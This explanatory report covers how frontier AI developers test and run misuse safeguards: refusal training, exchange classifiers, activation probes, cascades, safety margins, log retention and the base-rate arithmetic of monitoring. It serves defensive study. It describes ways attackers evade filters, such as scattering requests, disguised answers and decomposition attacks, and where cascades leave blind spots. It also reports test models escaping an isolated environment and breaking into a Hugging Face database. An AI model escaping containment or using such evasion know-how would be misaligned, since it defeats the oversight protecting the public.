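# Misuse monitoring and safety guardrails for frontier AI models: how they are tested before and during release

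## What misuse safeguards are and when they are tested

A misuse safeguard, or guardrail, is any measure that stops people from using an AI model to cause harm or detects attempts to do so. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic put their strongest safeguards on frontier models, today's most capable general-purpose systems, mainly to guard against cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Safeguards can include training the model to refuse certain requests, filters that block requests, rules about who can have an account, and human review of past conversations.

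Clifford writes in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, that no available method is wholly reliable. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that safeguards against misuse had improved but remained fragile against sophisticated attacks, according to the summary in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and developers can usually address the jailbreaks they know about. It is much harder to show that monitoring also catches new attacks, which competent attackers have every reason to look for.

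Misuse means a person using a model to cause harm. Models can also cause harm without being directed to, which people in the field call misalignment or loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that test versions of its models, running without guardrails, had escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The public never had access to those models, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report also separates malicious use from malfunctions, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

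This section is about people misusing models, rather than models misbehaving on their own. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of frontier developers, presents the same detection methods as useful against both problems. Test evidence about a model's own behavior doesn't carry over to misuse as easily, because a test of a model left to itself doesn't include a malicious user who can rethink and return with a different approach and a different account.

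### Why the safeguards now carry weight

Developers first tried to prevent misuse by holding a model back. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, for fear that people would use it to produce convincing fake news. It released larger and larger versions from May, and the whole model in November, when the feared harms had not appeared. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, companies then settled on securing models and releasing them rather than withholding them. They used refusal training, bug bounties and red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat the safeguards and find weaknesses before attackers do). In April 2026 Anthropic returned to withholding when it limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to eleven named partners and some 40 further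 organisations, for defensive work only. Anthropic had more evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. By its own figures, the model produced 181 working exploits on a benchmark of Firefox flaws, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball acknowledged that some people doubted the danger, but he thought the partner firms and the American government plainly took it seriously.

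Most large developers now write down in advance how capable a model has to be before it needs stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, counted twelve companies with published safety policies and found such capability thresholds in nine of them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels. A model is at "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and at "Critical" if it opens a qualitatively new one. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is at High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

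Developers have since put their own models in these categories. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's coming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and on 1 September the company placed GPT-6 Astra at that level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI gave the same rating in November to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, after rating the previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber, High. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) revised the company's separate threshold for novel weapons.

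A company's rating of its own model in this way is a judgement, often a cautious one, and is not evidence that anyone has done harm with the model. But the rating does change what the safeguards have to do. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable's safeguards are what "allows us to make it available to all users". The public model therefore still has the dangerous ability, and the safeguards are the main thing stopping anyone with an account from using that ability.

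### The layers

Developers combine several safeguards, which they call defence in depth. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems running alongside the main one, judge whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. Access rules determine who may use which version, and trusted-access programmes give vetted users a model with some safeguards lifted. Offline monitoring reviews stored conversations to find patterns that no single message shows. Account bans remove users caught by the other safeguards. OpenAI's bans can extend to a user's other accounts and to attempts to open new ones, according to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*.

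The list varies a little between sources. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the research organisation GovAI, adds training data filtering, which is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this is difficult because much of biology and computer security is useful to both defenders and attackers, and a model may infer things it was not directly taught.

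Anthropic's November 2026 models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, combine several layers of safeguards. Fable's classifiers block requests for high-risk security work and most biology research. Anthropic then passes the blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, instead of simply refusing it. This is called a fallback. A security firm that needs more than the fallback offers can apply to a verification programme and use Mythos, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes.

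Each layer has a weakness that another is supposed to cover. A banned user may come back under a new name. Access rules depend on knowing who the customer is, and the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* gives the example of a Chinese parent company under American restrictions that can legally get access through a subsidiary in Singapore. Testing is needed to find out whether the layers do cover for each other. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing each one alone, to find its faults, and then all of them together, because layers that work in isolation can still leave gaps when combined.

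### Who tests, and at what stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. For misuse, it is useful to divide external deployment further, because a model available to twenty companies has very different users from one available to anyone. The four stages are then internal testing, release to a limited group of partners, general release, and the months of use afterwards.

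Most deliberate testing happens in the first stage. The developer's safety staff do much of it, and they bring in contractors with expertise in biology or security to attack the safeguards. Government institutes and independent groups may also get early access. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, all tested the underlying model, according to Help Net Security. Testing the underlying model may mean testing a version without guardrails, which evaluators often use to find out what the model can do at its worst. Such a test shows how much the safeguards have to block, but a separate test with the safeguards switched on is needed to find out whether they work.

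In the second stage the developer picks the users. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security work, and planned to extend it to every approved customer of that tier over the following weeks. These customers use the model mainly to do their own work, but their use shows the developer where the safeguards hinder legitimate work and whether its vetting works. Bounty hunters, whom a company pays for reporting weaknesses, can take part at any stage, depending on when the company opens its programme and to whom.

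General release opens the model to everyone else, including attackers, and the developer then learns from their traffic. Traffic is much more useful for measuring how often safeguards block requests than for judging whether they block the right ones. In early testing across its products, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with a drop of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. The company also said that the safeguards were as robust as before. The block count can't settle whether that is true, because the drop could come from fewer false alarms, more missed attacks, or both. Distinguishing these requires a test in which someone knows which requests were harmful.

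Testing continues after release, and many of the company policies that METR compared provide for this. Stored logs matter most at this stage because developers can use them to find what their live filters missed, but keeping logs somewhat reduces the privacy of users who would rather the company kept no record.

Outsiders still see little of this testing, and those who want to test a safeguard before release largely depend on the developer for access. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four independent evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) what it called "deep access" to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments concern alignment, and safeguards on models during training and internal use. These assessments are mainly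 about what models do by themselves, and they cover customers' misuse of released models only marginally, if at all. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, with regulators able to block a release.

### Meeting real attackers before general release

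A red-teamer imitates an attacker, while a live threat is a person actually trying to misuse a system in service. In September 2026, for instance, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Real attackers have goals, patience and knowledge that testers may lack, so a developer would like its safeguards to face them before its strongest model is widely available. It can arrange this in two ways.

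One approach is to put new safeguards on a weaker model first, so that if a filter misses something, the attacker gets help from a less capable model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said it would introduce new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model and refine them there before making Mythos-class models broadly available, The Decoder reported.

The other way is to release the strong model to a few users, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. This tests the safeguards on requests that draw on the model's full ability. But these users have passed a check, and if the check works, few of them are attackers. A month with little misuse among them is therefore weak evidence of how well the same safeguards would work if the model were released to the public.

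The public does use the weaker model, but a trial on it can also miss attacks. Someone with an unpublished technique has little reason to reveal it by attacking a second-best model when a better one is coming. Such a trial will probably find many common attacks but fewer rare new ones.

### Three meanings of "novel attack"

People use "novel attack" to mean at least three different things, and a safeguard can do well against one and badly against another.

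The mildest kind of novelty is new wording for a known technique. Suppose a developer has trained its filter on harmful questions that attackers embedded in innocent-looking scenarios, and an attacker then puts one of those questions in a new scenario. A filter that misses it has more or less memorised its training examples.

New attack techniques are harder for a filter to catch. If a developer has only collected attacks that fit into one message, the filter's training data will contain nothing like an attack that builds up gradually over a long conversation. Developers search for new techniques and train against the ones they find. The Frontier Model Forum regards this as a baseline defence that may become a repeated cycle of new attacks and fixes, and may still fail against certain novel attacks.

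The third meaning is a new pattern spread over many requests or accounts. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) uses decomposition attacks to show why safeguards need context. In these attacks, the attacker breaks one clearly harmful question into a series of mundane technical ones. Illicit distillation, where someone trains their own model on another model's answers, can look similar. Many of the answers may be ordinary coding help, but OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that a model trained on enough of them may pick up skills that are also useful for hacking. A filter that judges one message at a time can miss the attack even if it judges every message correctly. Offline monitoring is more likely to catch it, provided that somebody connects the right conversations.

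When a developer reports that its monitor catches novel attacks, the significance of that result depends heavily on what was new about them. A computer can generate thousands of new wordings in an afternoon, but someone has to invent a new technique. To test a monitor against a pattern spread across many accounts, a tester needs realistic traffic from many accounts, probably over weeks. Only the developer has such traffic, and only once the model is in use.

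## How the filters and monitors work

Filters act during a conversation and can stop an answer before the user has read it. Offline monitoring takes place afterward, over days or weeks.

### From request to answer

If someone asks a Claude model about a toxic chemical, a classifier reads the question first and can stop the exchange before the model answers. Otherwise the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, while the checks continue. A probe, a very small classifier, reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. A larger classifier can reread the growing answer together with the question. One flag at any point ends the answer. The model may also decline by itself because of its refusal training.

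When a request is flagged, the developer can either show a refusal or have another model answer as a fallback. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation went to the older Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. In early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. A false alarm disrupts an honest user less with a fallback than with a refusal, so the developer can use a stricter filter. But a fallback is only as safe as the older model, and an attacker can learn from the notice that the filter caught the last attempt.

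### Why a classifier should read the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt its filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates artificial training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. In the first version, from 2025, one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer. That version increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

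Further testing found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material so that the input classifier did not flag it. They could also get answers in disguised language, which a classifier did not flag when it checked the answer without the request.

Such disguises also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, on which it normally scored 74.2%. Under one attack it scored 32.3%, not far above guessing, and under another it scored 49%. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get poor advice. The gap between the two scores still worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers can find other disguises that do less damage to the answers.

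Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which first reads the request alone and then reads each new batch of the answer together with the request. A coded answer is easier to recognise next to the request that set up the code, and the pieces of a scattered request tend to come together once the model starts responding. The team used the existing input classifier without training it on exchanges. Any gain without such training is encouraging for novel attacks, because nobody can supply training examples of those in advance. But the added context may not explain all of it, because the input classifier was also larger than the old output classifier.

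To measure the gain, Anthropic paid outside testers to attack both designs. Each tester had to find one strategy that got detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Language models graded the answers against a checklist, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries to the older design and two in about 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. Four of the attacks on the older design succeeded on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own account. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

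### Cheap checks first

The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair. Most of that money went to examining harmless exchanges closely, because they make up almost all traffic. A cascade avoids this by having a small classifier check every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues used a first-stage model that needed about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the small model uses one unit of compute per exchange and the large one uses three, the cascade averages 1.3 units per exchange (one plus a tenth of three), compared with three for checking everything with the large model. The real system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the cascade, because the updated second-stage classifier alone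 cut compute by a factor of three.

The first stage, a small classifier, can flag exchanges liberally, since a false alarm there uses only a little computation and doesn't interrupt anyone. Misses are a bigger problem, because the large classifier checks only the exchanges that the small one flags. The team set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples in Anthropic's internal red-teaming data. That is a reasonable method, but it gives much less assurance about attacks that look nothing like those examples.

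OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first tier filters by topic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier in the GPT-5 safeguards checks whether the content is about biology, and only content that is goes on to checks that use more compute. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak instead. A topic filter probably sends more harmless traffic to the second tier, but rewording a biology question to sound respectable doesn't get it past the filter, because the topic hasn't changed.

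### What a probe reads

A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again from the beginning. The protected model has already done that work, and a probe reuses the results. At each token it calculates

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned in training, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues work out the cost for Gemma 3, a family of openly available models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

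Such a probe is hard to train because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to score answers that are still unfinished. Two exchanges might have the same harmless opening, with only one turning harmful later. Ordinary training would teach the probe to give that opening a one-half probability of harm. The team therefore gave more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. If z is the probe's raw score before σ, each token's weight is proportional to exp(z/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weighting favours high scores. With τ = 1, which the team used, a token scoring +2 counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −4. This weighting barely penalises the probe for giving the harmless opening a low score, but heavily penalises a confident false alarm. The team also averaged scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd token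 couldn't cause a whole answer to be flagged.

The best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. It missed fewer attacks than the small first-stage classifier and nearly matched the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. Because the attacks were recorded, the test did not include attackers adapting to the probe.

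### The production version

The final design uses a probe as the first stage. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's 55% of the weight. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran this version as a shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, scoring the traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests.

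| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

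The clearest result is that the production version uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and nearly 30 times less than the older pair. Most of the fall in refusals can't be due to the new design. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but Anthropic's more recent implementation of the old design refused only 0.073%. The production version also refused slightly more than the cascade before it.

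Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. At the older pair's rate, their 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four. Finding only one is a good sign, but if finds were independent, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none at that rate. For the two later designs, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably made the testers more effective, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

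The paper's main result is that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But the paper also uses a definition from Anthropic's earlier work, in which a universal jailbreak consistently works on a majority of the target questions in a field. The one high-risk vulnerability arguably meets that definition.

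A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists. No paid tester in the two-stage cascade's programme got the system to answer all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is.

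### The safety margin

Every classifier needs a threshold, and the developer has to choose between blocking more harmless requests and letting more harmful ones through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

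For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four classes:

| Class | Example request | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Write ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Develop an exploit for a penetration test | Block, until Anthropic has better ways of limiting access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scan publicly accessible systems | Allow in many cases, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
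| Benign | Fix an already identified flaw in some code | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

"Dual use" means that the same work can help attackers or defenders. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own systems, makes many of the same requests as a criminal. The difference is whether the system's owner has agreed. A filter that reads only the conversation cannot reliably check this, which is largely why trusted-access programmes exist.

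The risk class of a request can change even if its wording stays the same. Anthropic counts a search for software flaws as high-risk dual use when other widely available models couldn't find those flaws, and as low-risk once other models or tools can. Fable's classifiers should block only the high-risk searches. The boundary therefore moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, and the developer has to keep adjusting the classifiers.

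The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behavior, and if the classifier starts blocking well short of dangerous requests, a narrow jailbreak may unlock only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic classed a method that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026 as a jailbreak of this kind. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same software flaws that the researchers got Fable to identify. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so blocking this technique may have withheld very little.

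Anthropic initially went much further for biology. At launch, it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the fallback, because it no longer trusted a narrow filter on weapons questions to be enough. Blocking nearly a whole subject works fairly well against new attacks, since an unfamiliar attack is still about biology, but it also makes the model much less useful to biologists.

### Looking back through stored conversations

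To find a campaign spread over many conversations, the developer has to keep those conversations and compare them.

Anthropic gives this reason for the retention rule it introduced on 9 June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers its Mythos-class models, which include Fable and Mythos. Consumer accounts already had a retention period. The change affected business customers with "zero data retention". Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that, under this arrangement, the provider analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. Anthropic's examples of what only stored data can reveal include state espionage, data extortion, and floods of slightly different versions of one prompt.

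Software searches the traffic first, because no team could read a month of it. Anthropic says that its staff can't read retained conversations by default. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a log that they can't alter records each time they do. If a reviewer confirms misuse, the developer can close the account and look for related ones. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. A campaign that makes only a few unremarkable requests in any one month might therefore escape detection.

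Businesses objected strongly to the data retention requirement. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned in June that using a Mythos-class model voided a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare organisations and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data this way conflicted with their privacy obligations. Anthropic's promise not to train models on the data didn't solve the problem for firms whose rules restrict who may hold or see it.

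In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that lets a customer keep the logs in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or use of stolen credentials. The flags go to the customer, whose own staff investigate them, so no Anthropic employee has to read the traffic. Help Net Security points out that the customer then needs staff to handle the alerts.

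The Stack reported that OpenAI had announced something similar the month before. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* gives its name as Private Safety Processing.

Customer-held logs should work well when an outsider has stolen a company's login, because the company wants to catch the thief. They are much weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the alert then goes to the attacker. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 organisations, including the largest American banks, and a large bank seems more likely to have its credentials stolen than to build a weapon. An attack that runs through several companies' accounts would also leave traces in separate logs, which presumably makes it harder to piece together.

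Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready, with its phased introduction starting in autumn 2026. Anthropic argues that checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough to detect the most sophisticated misuse, so by its own reasoning it accepted weaker detection for those customers in the meantime.

### OpenAI's escalating monitors

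OpenAI's most detailed description of staged monitoring is about misalignment, mostly in its internal traffic. The design is also relevant to misuse, because both kinds of monitor must find a few bad cases in an enormous amount of ordinary activity.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system as it stood on 29 October 2026. Activation probes screen the traffic first. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even if they raise false alarms. An AI reviewer then examines an agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the available transcripts, reconstructs what happened, and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says that a further automated investigation and a human response follow.

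OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that its probes have passed as harmless. This partly makes up for the main weakness of a cascade, which is that later stages don't check what the first stage lets through. If the reviewer finds problems in the sample, OpenAI can multiply their number by 20 to estimate how many the probes missed. This can reveal new kinds of attack, as long as the reviewer recognises them. The sample can easily miss rare attacks, though. An attack that happens three times has about an 86% chance of not being sampled at all.

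This kind of monitoring takes a lot of computation. In August, OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

OpenAI protects against misuse and misalignment together in external deployment, using blocking filters as well as monitoring. Its work on distillation is the clearest example of combining fast and slow layers against misuse. OpenAI uses classifiers and API protections alongside investigations of coordinated attempts to extract a model's abilities, and says this brings its approach closer to the one it uses for biology and cybersecurity.

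### Which layer could catch a new attack

If an attacker only rewords a known technique, a classifier that reads the request should be able to catch it, provided it has learned what harmful requests ask for and not just how past attackers phrased them. A probe has a similar chance of catching it, and a safety margin helps with wordings that look doubtful but not clearly harmful.

A request that uses a new technique may look like nothing in the training data. The exchange classifier is then the most promising filter, because the answer still has to contain something useful to the attacker. But in a cascade, the exchange classifier checks the answer only if the first stage flags something. A wide safety margin won't help if the technique makes a harmful request look plainly safe. The developer might discover the technique later by reviewing a random sample of passed traffic or by investigating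 an account already flagged for another reason.

A developer has a realistic chance of detecting misuse spread across many requests or accounts only if it stores the data, and its software must still link the right accounts before that data is deleted. If the attacker divides the work between models from different companies, no single developer's logs contain the whole pattern.

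## The arithmetic of catching rare misuse

Some limits on monitoring follow from arithmetic alone, and the most important one arises because serious misuse is rare.

### Ten dangerous conversations in ten million

A hypothetical service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor has 95% recall, meaning it flags 95% of the dangerous conversations, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. On an average day, the monitor flags 9.5 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one in a thousand flagged conversations is dangerous.

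In general, if π is the share of conversations that are dangerous (the base rate), r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When π is one in a million, f affects this share far more than r does. Raising recall to 100% would add one correct flag every two days, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 5,000 wrong flags a day. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about the base rate of one in a million.

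Most people intuitively ignore the base rate, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated how the base rate affects software that detects break-ins to computer systems. He imagined a site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion needed a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% were real. Axelsson's intrusion records were 20 times as common as the dangerous conversations in the example above.

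Detectors were slow to reach such low false-alarm rates. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning systems for intrusion detection still raised false alarms on about 1 in 100 harmless events, with a rare exception at 1 in 1,000. Anthropic's production classifiers seem to do better, though at a different task: they flagged 0.05% of real requests, or 1 in 2,000, in their trial run. At that rate, the hypothetical service would still get about 5,000 flags a day.

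Because misuse is rare, a monitor that never flagged anything would still classify 99.9999% of the hypothetical service's conversations correctly. A developer therefore shows very little by reporting high accuracy, or by reporting that nearly all the traffic its monitor let through was harmless.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the same service can choose between three threshold settings, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag:

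| Hypothetical setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Dangerous conversations flagged per day | Harmless conversations flagged per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (few flags) | 80% | 0.01% | 8 | 1,000 | about 10 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | about 100 |
| Loose (many flags) | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 100,000 | about 1,000 |

Moving from the middle setting to the loose one catches two more dangerous conversations every five days but adds 90,000 false alarms a day. That could still be justified if one missed conversation might contribute to a mass-casualty weapon.

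The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. If the system only blocks an answer or uses a fallback model, the middle setting disrupts one harmless conversation in a thousand, and a company may well accept that, or a higher rate if it wants a safety margin. If a flag leads to human review or a ban, 10,000 errors a day is far too many. Axelsson concluded from studies of people who supervise industrial plants that most operators would lose faith in a device long before half of its alarms were false. Someone who reads a thousand harmless conversations for each dangerous one will probably start to skim, and then the whole system will catch less misuse than the monitor's recall suggests.

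*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind set thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team minimised a weighted sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, with more weight on false alarms. Much security work is dual-use, so a probe can easily flag legitimate requests.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) instead measures recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%. It avoids the F1 score, a common measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, because F1 changes with the proportion of harmful cases, and misuse is much rarer in the world than in a benchmark. On the hypothetical service, a false-positive rate below 10% could still mean nearly a million false alarms a day, so good recall within this limit doesn't show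 that a monitor would be usable at that scale.

Better monitors ease the trade-off between missed misuse and false alarms, mostly by reducing false alarms. *BELLS-O* (2026) compared systems for supervising language models and found that newer or larger models within a family mostly raised fewer false alarms in jailbreak detection, but didn't catch appreciably more jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had roughly half the false-positive rate of Sonnet 4.5. A developer could in principle use that improvement to lower the threshold for flagging and catch more jailbreaks.

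### Adding a second stage

Suppose the hypothetical service sends everything its monitor flags to a second, more careful stage, which keeps 95% of the dangerous conversations and 1% of the harmless ones. About 9 of the 9.5 dangerous conversations remain, along with about 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones. One flag in twelve is now correct, and two people can review all 109 in a day.

Requiring both stages to flag a conversation lowers overall recall to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The DeepMind design uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low, and sends only the cases in between, about 8%, to a larger model. Kramár and colleagues measured a lower error rate for this combination than for the probe or the larger model alone, although the error bars were wide.

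The 90% is an average over many different attacks. If all ten dangerous conversations on some day use the same jailbreak, and both stages miss it, the system catches none of them. Both recall figures can still be accurate, because the jailbreak is among the 5% of attacks that each stage misses.

Shared weaknesses undermine the case for defence in depth even more. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and either one can block an answer, together they should miss only 0.25%, provided their misses are unrelated. If they miss the same attacks, they still miss 5%, and an attacker who finds one of those attacks can use it every time. Filters trained on the same red-teaming data probably share many blind spots. It therefore helps that Anthropic's probe and larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, at least on recorded attacks.

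The two stages' false alarms also overlap. The first stage passes on 10,000 harmless conversations because they look dangerous, so they are harder to clear than average traffic. If the second stage flagged 10% of them instead of 1%, reviewers would get about 1,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

### How new attacks lower recall

A single recall figure mixes attacks that the monitor was built to catch with attacks that are new to it. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of known attacks and 40% of novel ones. If s is the share of attacks that are novel, then

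overall recall = (1 − s) × 99% + s × 40%

If 5% of attacks are novel, overall recall is 96%. If half are novel, the same monitor's overall recall is 69.5%. A measured recall of 96% therefore reflects the mix of attacks in the test as much as the monitor.

Attackers change this mix by keeping the methods that work. Suppose 950 of 1,000 attackers use known methods, 50 use novel ones, and the developer bans everyone the monitor flags. About 10 of the 950 get through, and 30 of the 50. Novel methods made up 5% of the attacks but account for about three-quarters of the successes. If the survivors attack again with the same methods and the monitor's two catch rates stay the same, it catches only 54% of them. Even that figure is probably too high, because an attack that got past the monitor once is likely to get past it again. Successful attackers may also tell others, who then give up the known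 methods.

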